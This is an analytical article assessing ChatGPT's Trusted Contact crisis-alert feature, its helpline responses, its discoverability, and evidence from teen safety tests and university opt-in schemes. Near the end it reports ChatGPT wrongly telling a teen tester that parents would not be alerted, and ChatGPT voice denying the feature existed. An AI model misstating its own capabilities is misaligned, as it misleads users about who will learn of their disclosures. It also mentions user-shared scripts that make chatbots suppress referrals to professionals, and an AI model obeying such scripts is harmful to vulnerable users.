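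OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule for when ChatGPT makes the offer. Its launch post and main help page describe a process that starts when the user adds a contact, and mention no earlier prompt from ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have tested the offer independently, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed or expanded Raila's statement since September.

### Four responses that are easy to confuse

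A report that ChatGPT "suggested getting support" could refer to several different things:

- ChatGPT gives the user a helpline, such as 988. This requires no set-up.
- ChatGPT offers the feature, by telling a user who has no contact that they can set one up.
- ChatGPT urges a user who already has an active contact to write to or call that person.
- OpenAI sends the contact an alert, after human review.

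Only the alert reaches another person without further effort from the user. The user has to act on a helpline number, an offer or a suggestion to call a friend, and may be in no state to do so.

ChatGPT also gives general advice to talk to a loved one, which doesn't depend on the user knowing about Trusted Contact. It gave Sophie Rottenberg such advice long before the feature existed. Anyone testing whether ChatGPT offers Trusted Contact needs to avoid counting this advice as an offer.

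OpenAI has described helplines more fully than any other response. Its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small messages, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", that appear when the company's systems detect content that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Both what the user types and web pages the user opens in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can trigger them. OpenAI's partner ThroughLine supplies helplines for the user's location. OpenAI doesn't pass on any of the conversation, so callers have to explain things from the beginning.

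These messages have a much broader trigger than alerts, for which OpenAI requires a "serious safety concern." The message "Help is available" doesn't mean that a reviewer is reading the conversation or that the user's contact will hear about it.

For people who aren't ready to contact a helpline, OpenAI suggests local clinics and directories, well-being apps, and Now Matters Now, the non-profit run by Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who tried the set-up form for NPR. The list doesn't include Trusted Contact. It may be older than the feature, but adding Trusted Contact would take one line, and people reading the list are among those most likely to want it.

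### How reliably ChatGPT gives a helpline

The best independent evidence on helplines comes from accounts for teenagers, who can't use Trusted Contact. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a test by a branch of Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before and half after OpenAI's launch on 18 August 2026 of a set of protections also called ChatGPT for Teens.

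The test included 390 mental-health prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. The testers ran these on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and scored each response:

| Share of responses | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis helpline, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Named a crisis helpline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
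| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, all 201 prompts | 87% | 94% |

In the second round of testing, nearly a quarter of the responses about suicide didn't name a helpline. The Institute doesn't claim that the new teen settings caused the drop, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

OpenAI disputes this finding. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in helpline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be right. The Institute scored whether a response named a helpline, while OpenAI's count may include the separate "Help is available" messages. The count could also have risen because more teenagers were using the product. OpenAI's reply, as Fried reports it, includes no numbers, so there's no way to tell whether either explanation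 is correct.

The rise in the last row of the table is encouraging, but the test can't show how often a teenager would follow the advice.

### What happens when a contact is active

Suppose a man has named his sister as his Trusted Contact and she has accepted. He then types something to ChatGPT that suggests he is at serious risk.

OpenAI's automated monitoring flags the conversation. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify his sister, who is his Trusted Contact. In the same notice, it encourages him to contact her himself and, according to OpenAI, suggests ways to start the conversation. Meanwhile, what OpenAI calls a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends his sister an alert.

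The notice comes before the human review, and OpenAI promises that if users don't receive it, the conversation won't go to reviewers and nobody will alert the contact. Users who haven't received a notice can therefore rely on their contact not having been alerted. Users who have received one can't tell either way, because reviewers may decide against an alert, and OpenAI doesn't describe any second message that tells the user what they decided. The man could go all evening without knowing whether his sister has been alerted.

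There's a good case for warning him first. He agreed to the feature on an ordinary day, perhaps months earlier, and the warning prepares him for a worried phone call. It also lets him tell his sister in his own words, which would probably be better for both of them than a message from a technology company. But someone who regrets opting in can respond to the warning by withdrawing. OpenAI doesn't say whether an alert still goes out if a user removes the contact while reviewers are examining the case.

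OpenAI says it strives to complete the review in under an hour, but it doesn't appear to have published how often it does. The target also leaves out the time before the contact sees the alert. If a user types a message at 9 p.m., the reviewers finish at 10 and his sister next looks at her phone at 10:40, she finds out 100 minutes after he typed it. An hour is quick for a human check on a service of this size, but it is slow for someone in immediate danger, who needs 988 or the emergency services.

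The alert contains very little information for the trusted contact. In its published sample, OpenAI writes that it "recently detected" a conversation in which the person discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way, and asks the contact to reach out. It adds that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe, that the system may have misread the conversation, and that emergency services or a helpline can assist if the danger seems immediate. It doesn't give the time of the conversation. "Recently" might mean half an hour ago or yesterday, and the contact would probably act differently in each case. Including the time would reveal almost nothing private, so it isn't obvious why OpenAI leaves it out.

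OpenAI gives contacts fuller advice on a separate help page. It suggests finding a private moment, starting with something general and then, if the contact is worried about suicide, asking about it plainly. OpenAI says research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If the contact can't reach the person, it suggests trying another way and considering asking someone else the person trusts to check on them. This is sensible in an emergency, but it means that people the user didn't choose may learn about the concern.

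Descriptions of the feature sometimes make alerts sound more automatic than they are. In its summary of what Raila said in August, NPR wrote that the chatbot "will" alert the user's contact if it detects a serious safety risk. OpenAI uses "may" on its own pages, and people review the detection before an alert is sent.

### Self-harm or suicide?

OpenAI has described the trigger for an alert in two ways. In its May 2026 launch post, OpenAI wrote that the system looks for users who may have discussed harming themselves, and that the alert mentions self-harm. In the August version of its help page, OpenAI referred to users who may be talking about suicide, and the sample alert mentioned suicide.

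Self-harm and suicide overlap, but some people injure themselves without wanting to die. Under the May wording, a conversation about that could lead to an alert if reviewers thought it serious enough. It probably couldn't under the August wording, but if it did, the contact would get a standard message saying, wrongly, that the person had discussed suicide. That could badly frighten the contact and leave the user feeling misrepresented.

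OpenAI may have been using the words loosely, but one of its alerts to parents, which the Youth AI Safety Institute received during its test, refers to a prompt that may be related to "suicide or self-harm". The company evidently has wording that covers both, which makes it somewhat more likely that it narrowed the adult feature on purpose. Until OpenAI clears this up, a user who wants their contact to hear about self-injury shouldn't rely on the feature for that.

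Before the launch, Futurism asked whether Trusted Contact would detect signs of mania, delusions or psychosis. It thought the feature could especially help people with a diagnosed mental illness who know that heavy chatbot use might worsen their condition. Neither of OpenAI's descriptions mentions those signs, so someone who stops sleeping and becomes convinced of a conspiracy, but doesn't mention suicide or self-harm, would apparently not trigger an alert.

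### Risk that builds up over time

Explicit statements about suicide are easy to recognize, but a person may instead drop hints over several hours, or mention a loss on Monday and ask an odd question on Thursday that seems harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published a week after Trusted Contact launched, explains how the company tries to handle such cases.

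OpenAI trains ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when it responds to later requests in the same conversation. Across separate conversations, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for the purpose. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. These notes allow ChatGPT to be more careful with a question on Thursday if the user showed warning signs in a different conversation on Monday.

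OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had designed to be difficult. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company doesn't give the starting rates, though, and the results mean little without them. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of the long test conversations, a 50% improvement would bring it to

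0.40 × 1.5 = 0.60,

and it would still fail in four out of ten. If it had started at 60%, it would reach 90% and fail in only one out of ten.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is decent, but some summaries could still be wrong about a person's state of mind, and OpenAI doesn't describe any way for users to see or correct them.

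OpenAI says a summary can help ChatGPT calm the conversation down, withhold dangerous details and point towards safer alternatives, all of which concern its replies to the user. The company doesn't explain whether the summaries also feed the monitoring that leads to an alert, or the decision to offer Trusted Contact. It would be odd to keep a system that detects a slow decline separate from the one that can alert a relative, but nothing OpenAI has published rules that out.

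### An offer in the middle of a crisis

The table sets out what a user can expect in four situations, going by what OpenAI has published and what Raila told NPR.

| Situation | Helpline | Offer | Urging the user to write to the contact | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Available | ChatGPT "may" make one if the user is typing | Only general advice to talk to someone | Impossible |
| Invitation pending | Available | Already overtaken by the invitation | Not described by OpenAI | Impossible until the person accepts |
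| Contact active | Available | Not needed | Yes, if monitoring flags a serious concern | Possible after human review |
| ChatGPT voice | ChatGPT told NPR it can suggest 988 | Not available in September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, even with an active contact |

"Available" doesn't mean certain, as the results from the teen accounts show. The last row rests on Raila's brief statement about voice.

Raila described ChatGPT offering Trusted Contact when a user is already struggling, before anyone has had time to accept the role. For example, a woman might tell ChatGPT at 11 p.m. that she is thinking about suicide, receive the offer, and invite a friend by 11:15. If the friend is asleep and doesn't accept until 7:30 the next morning, OpenAI has no one it can alert for those eight and a quarter hours.

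Even if the friend accepts, she may not be alerted about what happened overnight. OpenAI writes that "once they accept", the contact may hear from ChatGPT if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. This most naturally means that they must detect the concern after the friend accepts. If so, the conversation that led ChatGPT to make the offer would never produce an alert, and the friend would learn of the danger only if the woman told her or wrote to ChatGPT about suicide again.

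The invitation might still help that night if a friend who was awake saw it, worried and phoned. But a text from the woman saying she was having a terrible night would do the same thing faster, without a form. During a crisis, a helpline and a direct message to a friend are more useful than the Trusted Contact offer, which mainly prepares for a later crisis. It would be a mistake for ChatGPT to make only that offer and leave out the other two suggestions. Raila doesn't suggest that ChatGPT does this, but doesn't give the order of its suggestions either.

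### When OpenAI detects a risk and there is no contact

Most people whose conversations OpenAI's systems flag as concerning probably have no active Trusted Contact, if only because the feature is new and optional. Before the launch, Futurism asked what the company does with the information in those cases. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered directly, but part of the answer can be pieced together.

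ChatGPT can still show a helpline, and it may offer the Trusted Contact feature. OpenAI can presumably also write a safety summary, since its description of these summaries doesn't require the user to have a contact. The summary would let ChatGPT treat the user more carefully in later conversations.

It's less clear whether a person ever looks at the conversation. Before a human review, OpenAI sends users a notice that it may notify their trusted contact, which wouldn't make sense for someone without one. OpenAI also promises not to do a human review without sending this notice. This suggests that users without a contact don't get a human review under this feature. OpenAI could still have other review processes for suicide risk that it hasn't described on these pages. In August 2025, it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police.

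If that reading is right, opting in gets a user the only human attention in the process, as well as an alert. OpenAI doesn't present that attention as a reason to sign up.

One could argue that OpenAI should have people review the worst cases regardless, since a reviewer who found someone in immediate danger might at least be able to make ChatGPT's response more forceful. Futurism has raised the objection that some people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts because they don't want another person to know. If they learned that strangers at OpenAI might read the conversation, some would stop confiding in ChatGPT and would no longer see its helpline messages. Nobody has published the evidence needed to weigh these effects, but OpenAI could at least tell users which of the two policies it follows.

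### Evidence from alerts to parents

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it has sent to adult users' contacts, or how many flagged conversations its reviewers dismissed. The closest independent evidence is the Common Sense Media test, which directly measured the alerts OpenAI sends to parents of teenagers. Chatterjee (2026) covered the test for NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, less than a month after her article on Trusted Contact.

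The testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave them teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but the testers received no alerts.

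They did receive four alerts in a separate, much longer round of testing:

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13, before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Aged 13, after ChatGPT for Teens | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The delays in alerting parents are more informative than the number of alerts. Three days is a very long time for a parent not to know, even if the delay was much shorter for the later account. Four alerts from 792 prompts doesn't mean that OpenAI catches 0.5% of crises, because the prompts all came from two accounts and a parent doesn't need a new alert for every worrying message.

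The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a single conversation is. If that were also true of Trusted Contact, the feature might not send an alert when someone first tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. But a delay in activating alerts could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. OpenAI told the Institute that parent and teen accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it told Fried that much of the testing took place before then. This delay was most likely to affect the new accounts, while those with weeks of history had long since passed it, so the same pattern could appear even if history played no part.

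The Youth AI Safety Institute checked and found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stands by its interpretation, but it doesn't give the split, which matters a good deal with so few accounts. Only about half of them involved suicide or self-harm. If, say, three of those had been linked for long enough, a system that caught half of all such conversations would still miss all three with a probability of

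0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one time in eight. The test gives parents good reason not to rely on the alerts, particularly in the first hours, but it can't establish what sets them off. The three-hour wait is itself a useful discovery, because OpenAI added it to a help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, but that it keeps full editorial control. Its rating of "Unacceptable Risk" for ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in the world, does not appear to favour the industry.

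The results may not apply to adults, because OpenAI may use different thresholds for them than for teens. It has stated a clear preference only about alerting parents. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes the company's view that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent, even if some alarms are false. An adult has a stronger claim to privacy, so OpenAI might reasonably require more evidence before contacting a friend, which would make those alerts rarer than alerts to parents.

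One smaller finding resembles what NPR found in its search. ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though parental alerts were switched on. The model may not send the alerts itself, but a teenager would probably not make that distinction and could later feel deceived. Adults who ask ChatGPT whether anyone else will find out about a conversation also need an accurate answer.

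The Institute's method would work well for testing Trusted Contact. Testers could write the prompts in advance, have clinicians judge how serious each one is, and record separately whether ChatGPT gives a helpline, offers the feature or only advises talking to someone. For accounts with an active contact, the notice before human review would show when the automated system had flagged a conversation, even if no alert followed. Researchers would have to arrange the tests with OpenAI so that invented emergencies didn't delay the review of real ones.

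## Is "hard to find" a fair judgement?

NPR's headline is fair if "hard to find" means that people who have never heard of Trusted Contact are unlikely to come across it, and Chatterjee gathered useful evidence of that. It is unfair if it means that people who look for the feature in the settings have trouble locating it, because Chatterjee gathered almost no evidence that they do.

Both meanings concern discoverability, or how likely a user is to learn that a feature exists and reach it without directions. Splitting discoverability into five tests makes the headline easier to check.

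| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT tell users about the feature unprompted? | Nobody NPR checked with had heard of it from ChatGPT, and onboarding didn't mention it | Fail, in a small sample |
| Can someone who knows the name find it in the menus? | Settings has an entry called "Trusted contact" | Pass |
| Does asking ChatGPT lead there? | ChatGPT voice denied having the feature, then gave the right directions after a correction | Mixed |
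| Does ChatGPT offer it at the moment of need? | OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" | Undetermined |
| Can a user who has found it complete it? | Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, but the other person still has to accept | Mostly a pass |

### Weighing the results

The evidence that ChatGPT doesn't tell users about Trusted Contact has another weakness besides the small sample. The people NPR asked presumably hadn't been typing to ChatGPT about suicide. If OpenAI has decided to mention the feature only to users who seem distressed, none of the people NPR asked would have seen it mentioned, even if it was working as intended. So the search shows that ChatGPT doesn't tell everybody, but it can't show whether the people most at risk are told.

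For that reason, the missing evidence about how often ChatGPT offers the feature matters more than anything else in the table. If ChatGPT reliably offered it whenever somebody typed about suicidal thoughts, most of the people it was built for would hear about it without searching, and the headline would be wrong about them. If ChatGPT seldom offered it, the headline would be right about nearly everyone. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rate.

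Whether the feature is easy to find in the menu depends on knowing its name. Someone who has read that ChatGPT can contact a friend in an emergency, but has forgotten what the feature is called, would have to recognise it from the words "Trusted contact". Those words don't mention a crisis and could just as easily refer to a way of recovering a lost password. But the path OpenAI gives has only one step after Settings, and a person willing to read down the list would probably work it out.

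The mixed mark for asking ChatGPT rests on one spoken conversation, so it is provisional.

NPR was a little harsh about the form. The summary published with the article warns that the feature's "setup may prove challenging to someone in crisis", but it doesn't mention that Whiteside, a psychologist who works in suicide prevention, told NPR that even the wording was mostly easy to follow. The warning reflects her remark about being very upset, which was a sensible guess about how she might have coped in a different state.

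### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI didn't hide Trusted Contact, which got far more publicity and documentation than most app settings do. OpenAI announced the feature on 7 May 2026, and technology sites quickly covered it, in articles such as Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) and Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. Engadget told readers that they could name a contact in ChatGPT's settings, and Tom's Guide printed directions. OpenAI also gave the feature its own entry in Settings and wrote separate help pages for users and contacts.

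There are also decent reasons not to push the feature on every user. Someone opening ChatGPT for the first time to plan a holiday may not want a question about suicide, and may wonder why the company is asking. Each extra screen also makes people more likely to tap through the rest without reading. OpenAI's launch post quotes Arthur Evans of the American Psychological Association on helping people name someone in advance "while preserving their choice and autonomy", and repeated prompts would conflict with that aim.

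Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, raises a different worry, suggesting that when AI companies become too protective, the people most at risk may find ways around the safeguards. The argument is about safeguards in general, and a screen suggesting that you name a friend doesn't block anything. But it has some force here, because any honest description of Trusted Contact has to explain that OpenAI's systems look for signs of suicide risk in conversations. Some users would then be more careful about what they type, including users who would never have named a contact.

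### The reply

People don't look for a setting they don't know exists. The menu entry and help pages are useful to people who have already heard of the feature, so the defence depends heavily on the press coverage.

The coverage can't have reached most users. Suppose the launch stories reached ten million people who use ChatGPT, which would be a lot for news about a setting. That would be

10,000,000 / 900,000,000 ≈ 1.1%

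of the weekly users OpenAI reported in February. Readers of technology sites are also probably better than average at finding settings. And the number of users has kept growing: AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) appeared on 31 July. Someone who started using ChatGPT that month would have had to notice, in May, a story about a setting in an app they didn't use.

The autonomy argument is weaker than it looks, because a user who has never heard of the feature hasn't chosen to leave it off. OpenAI could mention the feature once during onboarding, with a button to skip.

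The University of York's *Trusted contact* describes a similar scheme with the same name as OpenAI's. The university invites students to name a trusted contact when they enrol, and it may get in touch with that person before an emergency if it has serious concerns that a student is at significant, imminent risk. York strongly recommends naming someone, but students don't have to, and they can opt out or change the details at any time. It would be unreasonable to call that pressure. York has an easier job than OpenAI because it already asks every student for an emergency contact, and a second box on the same form hardly stands out.

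The subject's sensitivity is a good reason to word the question carefully and ask it only once, but it doesn't justify leaving it out. "Easy to miss" would have been a more accurate headline than "hard to find", though no less critical of OpenAI.

### What happens when an institution asks everyone

The closest evidence on uptake comes from the University of Bristol, where students choose whether the university may contact a named parent, guardian or friend if it has serious concerns about their wellbeing. They choose when they register and again at the start of each academic year, according to *Implementing a whole-institution approach to mental health and wellbeing*, a page from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator.

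Nearly all students opt in to Bristol University's scheme for notifying an emergency contact about mental health concerns. In 2018, its first year, 94% signed up, according to HuffPost UK's *Bristol Uni Reveals 94% Of Students Sign Up To 'Mental Health Alerts'*. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) analysed records from a UK university and found that 91.2% of 29,799 students opted in in 2020, and 90.4% of 31,998 in 2021. The university is apparently Bristol, which helped fund the work and has a policy of the same name as the paper.

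OpenAI shouldn't expect anything like Bristol's 90%. Students there answered the question as part of required registration. The university employs wellbeing staff, and it had just had 11 suspected suicides in two years, so the reason for the question was clear. A ChatGPT user would be answering a technology company, and the person they named would have to accept an invitation within a week.

The Bristol figures also have no comparison group. Most students say yes when the university asks, but nobody tested how many would have signed up if Bristol had put the same choice in a menu and never mentioned it, though presumably far fewer would have.

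Researchers have often studied a related question, how much people's choices depend on what happens if they do nothing. In 2019 a team at Columbia Business School published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted decisions towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In its summary, the school describes this as people choosing the preselected one of two options about 27% more. That figure makes sense as percentage points. If people would otherwise split evenly, a shift of this size means that about 63% choose an option when it is the default, and 37% when the alternative is.

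The gain is smaller in absolute terms when few people would choose the option to begin with. Suppose 1% of users would turn on Trusted Contact by themselves, and suppose people's inclination to sign up follows a bell curve. The threshold for signing up is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average person. Moving everyone 0.68 closer leaves it at

2.33 − 0.68 = 1.65 standard deviations,

and about 5% of people are above that. So an average default effect would turn 1% into 5%, which is five times as many people but still a small minority.

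This comparison is looser than the one with Bristol. OpenAI can't switch Trusted Contact on for everyone, because it doesn't know whom to alert. The most it can do is ask users to name a contact during onboarding, so that they see the question without having to look for it. Studies of preselected options don't directly measure the effect of asking.

The effect also varied widely around that average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98%, meaning that 98% of the variation between studies' results was real rather than chance. Even among the studies that found a positive effect, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations. In the example above, that range would turn 1% into anything from 1.3% to about 6%. The study features the researchers examined explained only 6.7% of the variance, so there is no good way to predict where ChatGPT would fall.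 Defaults also made no difference in some attempts to increase vaccination and organ donation.

*Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification* discusses a school mental health screening programme in which participation fell from 85% to 66% when schools began requiring parents to opt in, instead of including pupils unless their parents objected. One likely reason was the difficulty of getting forms back. Participation fell by 19 points because parents had to act, even though the schools were still asking them for consent. An app that doesn't tell people there is anything to opt in to would presumably lose many more.

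Figures from other technology companies are less helpful. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026), published in May, announced that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year. That could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argued that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Both could be true, since enrolment could have doubled and still be low.

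Parental supervision is an uncertain guide to Trusted Contact in any case, because parents turn it on for somebody else.

### How many people at risk would have a contact

The number that matters is how many people at risk have somebody OpenAI can alert. Uptake among all users only helps to estimate it. If 1% of the roughly 1.35 million users who show signs of risk each week had an active contact, 13,500 would be covered, and at 10% the number would be 135,000. If AFP's figure of a billion refers to weekly users and the rate of risk hasn't changed, at least 1.5 million users show signs of risk each week, and each of these numbers rises by about a ninth.

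The calculation assumes that people at risk enrol as often as everyone else, and the Bristol records give some reason to doubt that. Students with probable clinical depression had 0.63 times the odds of opting in (the number who opted in divided by the number who didn't) of other students. If 91.2% of the other students opted in, then about 87% of those with probable depression did. That means about 13% of them didn't opt in, compared with about 9% of the other students.

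The same odds ratio reduces enrolment among people at risk by a larger proportion when few people enrol overall. The table applies this ratio to ChatGPT and also shows an opposite case, in which people at risk are twice as likely to enrol as others.

| Enrolment among all users | People at risk enrol equally often | They have 0.63 times the odds | They are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,500 | about 8,500 | 27,000 |
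| 10% | 135,000 | about 88,000 | 270,000 |

Depression isn't the same as suicide risk, and ChatGPT's users may not behave like British students. But the school screening programme supports the same conclusion, because when schools required parents to opt in, participation fell most among the pupils at greatest risk.

Users at risk may also be more likely to enrol than others. At Bristol everyone had to answer, whereas ChatGPT users mostly have to look for the feature, and people who have been through a crisis have a much better reason to look than those who haven't. Whiteside has spoken to people with experience of suicidal thoughts who wanted an option like this. If ChatGPT offers the feature only to users who are typing about suicidal thoughts, then everyone who signs up because of that offer has recently shown signs of risk, and enrolment in that group could be several times the average.

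That last possibility means low overall enrolment wouldn't prove the feature was failing. If only 1% of all users had a contact but 20% of those at risk did, the feature would cover 270,000 at-risk people a week, twice as many as if enrolment were 10% both overall and among those at risk.

Trusted Contact also may not alert the contact of everyone it covers. If Trusted Contact missed as many cases as the parental alerts seemed to in the Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed test, the number of people it helped would be well below every figure in the table.

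### Why nobody can check "good adoption"

OpenAI has given no figure to support "good adoption", and total enrolment alone wouldn't settle the question. The table shows that, for the same total enrolment, the number of at-risk people covered could be three times as high or a third as high.

The most useful number would be the share of users with an active contact among those whose conversations OpenAI's automated systems flag as a possible serious safety concern. Unlike total enrolment, it would directly measure how often the feature is ready when someone needs it, without assumptions about who enrols. OpenAI ought to be able to count this without identifying anybody. A second number, the share of new contacts that began with an offer from ChatGPT, would show how many users learned of the feature from the app itself.

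Privacy is unlikely to be the obstacle, because OpenAI publishes comparable totals about younger users. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story from 7 October, covers the company's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, OpenAI said, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. That is a specific claim about whether a safety feature works, and outsiders can at least argue with it. (They might ask how many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway.)

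In late October, OpenAI disclosed that between July and September 2026 it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of users or conversations. The description "good adoption" also lacks this context, and it doesn't include a number at all.

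In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, which includes the date of NPR's article. It will deal with preventing violence "and other community safety issues", so it might cover suicide, but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't listed the measurements it will contain. The company has committed to "meaningful findings" and can decide whether to include the number of people with a Trusted Contact.

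## When the feature should be offered, and who would accept it

Two of the suicide-prevention specialists in NPR's September article wanted people to name a contact before a crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University's school of public health, would ideally have ChatGPT offer Trusted Contact to every user before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who tried the set-up, described focus groups in which people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to choose someone in advance, while thinking clearly.

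Jennifer Lockman of the University of Alabama doubted that the people who most need a contact, those who have told no one about their suicidal thoughts, would name one when nudged by a chatbot, because many of them believe they are a burden. She still thought the feature gave people another chance of human support.

If Wilcox and Whiteside are right about when to ask, the offer that ChatGPT "may" make to someone typing about suicide comes at a bad time. Many of the people who receive it will probably turn it down, if Lockman is right about who would accept.

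### Before, during or after a crisis

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) asked Whiteside what goes on in the mind of someone contemplating suicide. Whiteside, who has had such thoughts herself, called it "an altered state of consciousness". Attention narrows to escaping the pain, and it becomes hard to hope, solve problems or remember having coped before. Choosing a contact requires the same abilities, since the user has to remember who has been kind and imagine a phone call going well.

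Whiteside also said that people in this state don't realise their feelings will probably be less intense in a few days, or even a few hours. ChatGPT could therefore make the offer a few days after a crisis, when the person is calmer but has a recent reason to want a contact. OpenAI may already be able to do this, because its safety summaries let ChatGPT consider warning signs from earlier conversations. Nothing the company has published suggests that it times offers this way.

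Asking everyone in advance means that some contacts may be out of date by the time they are needed, a problem that neither Wilcox nor Whiteside seems to have raised. A user who names a boyfriend at 25 may not want him to hear about a crisis at 30. The University of Bristol deals with this by asking its students again every year, and OpenAI could send a yearly reminder.

The focus groups are good evidence that some people want to choose in advance, but they can't show how many. Anyone who joins a focus group about suicidal thoughts has already told somebody about them, and Lockman is worried about people who haven't told anyone.

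### The belief that one is a burden

A well-developed theory supports Lockman's doubt. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the American psychologist Thomas Joiner set out in 2005, the wish to die comes from two painful states of mind. One is thwarted belongingness, the feeling of being alone and without relationships of mutual care. The other is perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one is a liability to other people, usually mixed with self-hatred. According to the theory, the danger is greatest when a person feels both and sees no prospect of change. The word "perceived" matters because the person's friends and family would usually be dismayed to hear of this belief.

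Researchers have tested the theory many times and found moderate support for it. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Chu and colleagues, 2017) pooled 122 samples from a decade of studies. People who felt both alone and like a burden tended to report more suicidal thoughts, but the combined effect was modest, and other arrangements of the same factors predicted risk about as well. Many of the studies also measured beliefs and suicidal thoughts at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first.

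None of this research involved asking people to name an emergency contact, so Lockman had to make an inference, but it seems a sound one to judge the feature by. Somebody who feels like a burden sees naming a friend as giving that friend a new and frightening job.

The belief that they are a burden may also be part of what brings people to ChatGPT. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR in August that this belief makes people feel they can't turn to each other, and that a free chatbot that doesn't judge them and is available at any hour has an obvious appeal. If so, users who confide in ChatGPT about suicide may be less willing to name a contact than equally distressed people who don't use it.

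But Kleiman and colleagues (2017) had adults at high risk answer short questions on their phones several times a day, and found that feelings of being a burden could change considerably within hours. Someone who would refuse to name a contact one night might agree a few days later, which is another reason to make the offer more than once.

Shame can have a similar effect. Laura Reiley told NPR that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had always been successful and saw falling apart as a sign of failure. When Whiteside read Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, she noticed that it never questioned the shame or explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. Whiteside wished it had told Rottenberg that many people in her situation have found someone they could trust after thinking that was impossible.

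Her criticism suggests that ChatGPT could offer Trusted Contact better by first asking what the person fears would happen if a friend knew. Whiteside listed some likely answers in her interview with Frances: people fear being judged, being treated differently and losing control of their choices. ChatGPT can't promise how a friend will react, but it can respond to the fear of losing control with facts about the feature, such as that the contact won't see the conversation.

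Even a well-worded offer won't reach everyone. Whiteside described scripts that suicidal people share online to turn a chatbot into a therapist. Some of these scripts tell the chatbot not to refer the user to professionals or outside resources, and a person who enters that instruction has already refused most of what Trusted Contact offers.

A friend's acceptance might itself help a user who expects to be a nuisance, because it is a small piece of evidence against that belief. Nobody can enrol another adult, but a friend or sister could offer first by saying "put me down as your contact", and then the user would no longer have to wonder whether asking is an imposition.

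### What trials of safety planning have found

Nobody appears to have published a trial of Trusted Contact. The nearest common practice in clinics is safety planning, in which a patient writes down what to do if suicidal thoughts return. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* lists six parts of a safety plan: recognising warning signs, coping alone, spending time with other people as a distraction, asking trusted family or friends for help, contacting professionals, and making one's surroundings safer. Trusted Contact roughly covers the fourth part.

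A clinician usually helps build the plan. In the pilot trial reported in *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, the clinician first discussed each participant's recent crisis with them, then guided them through the six steps.

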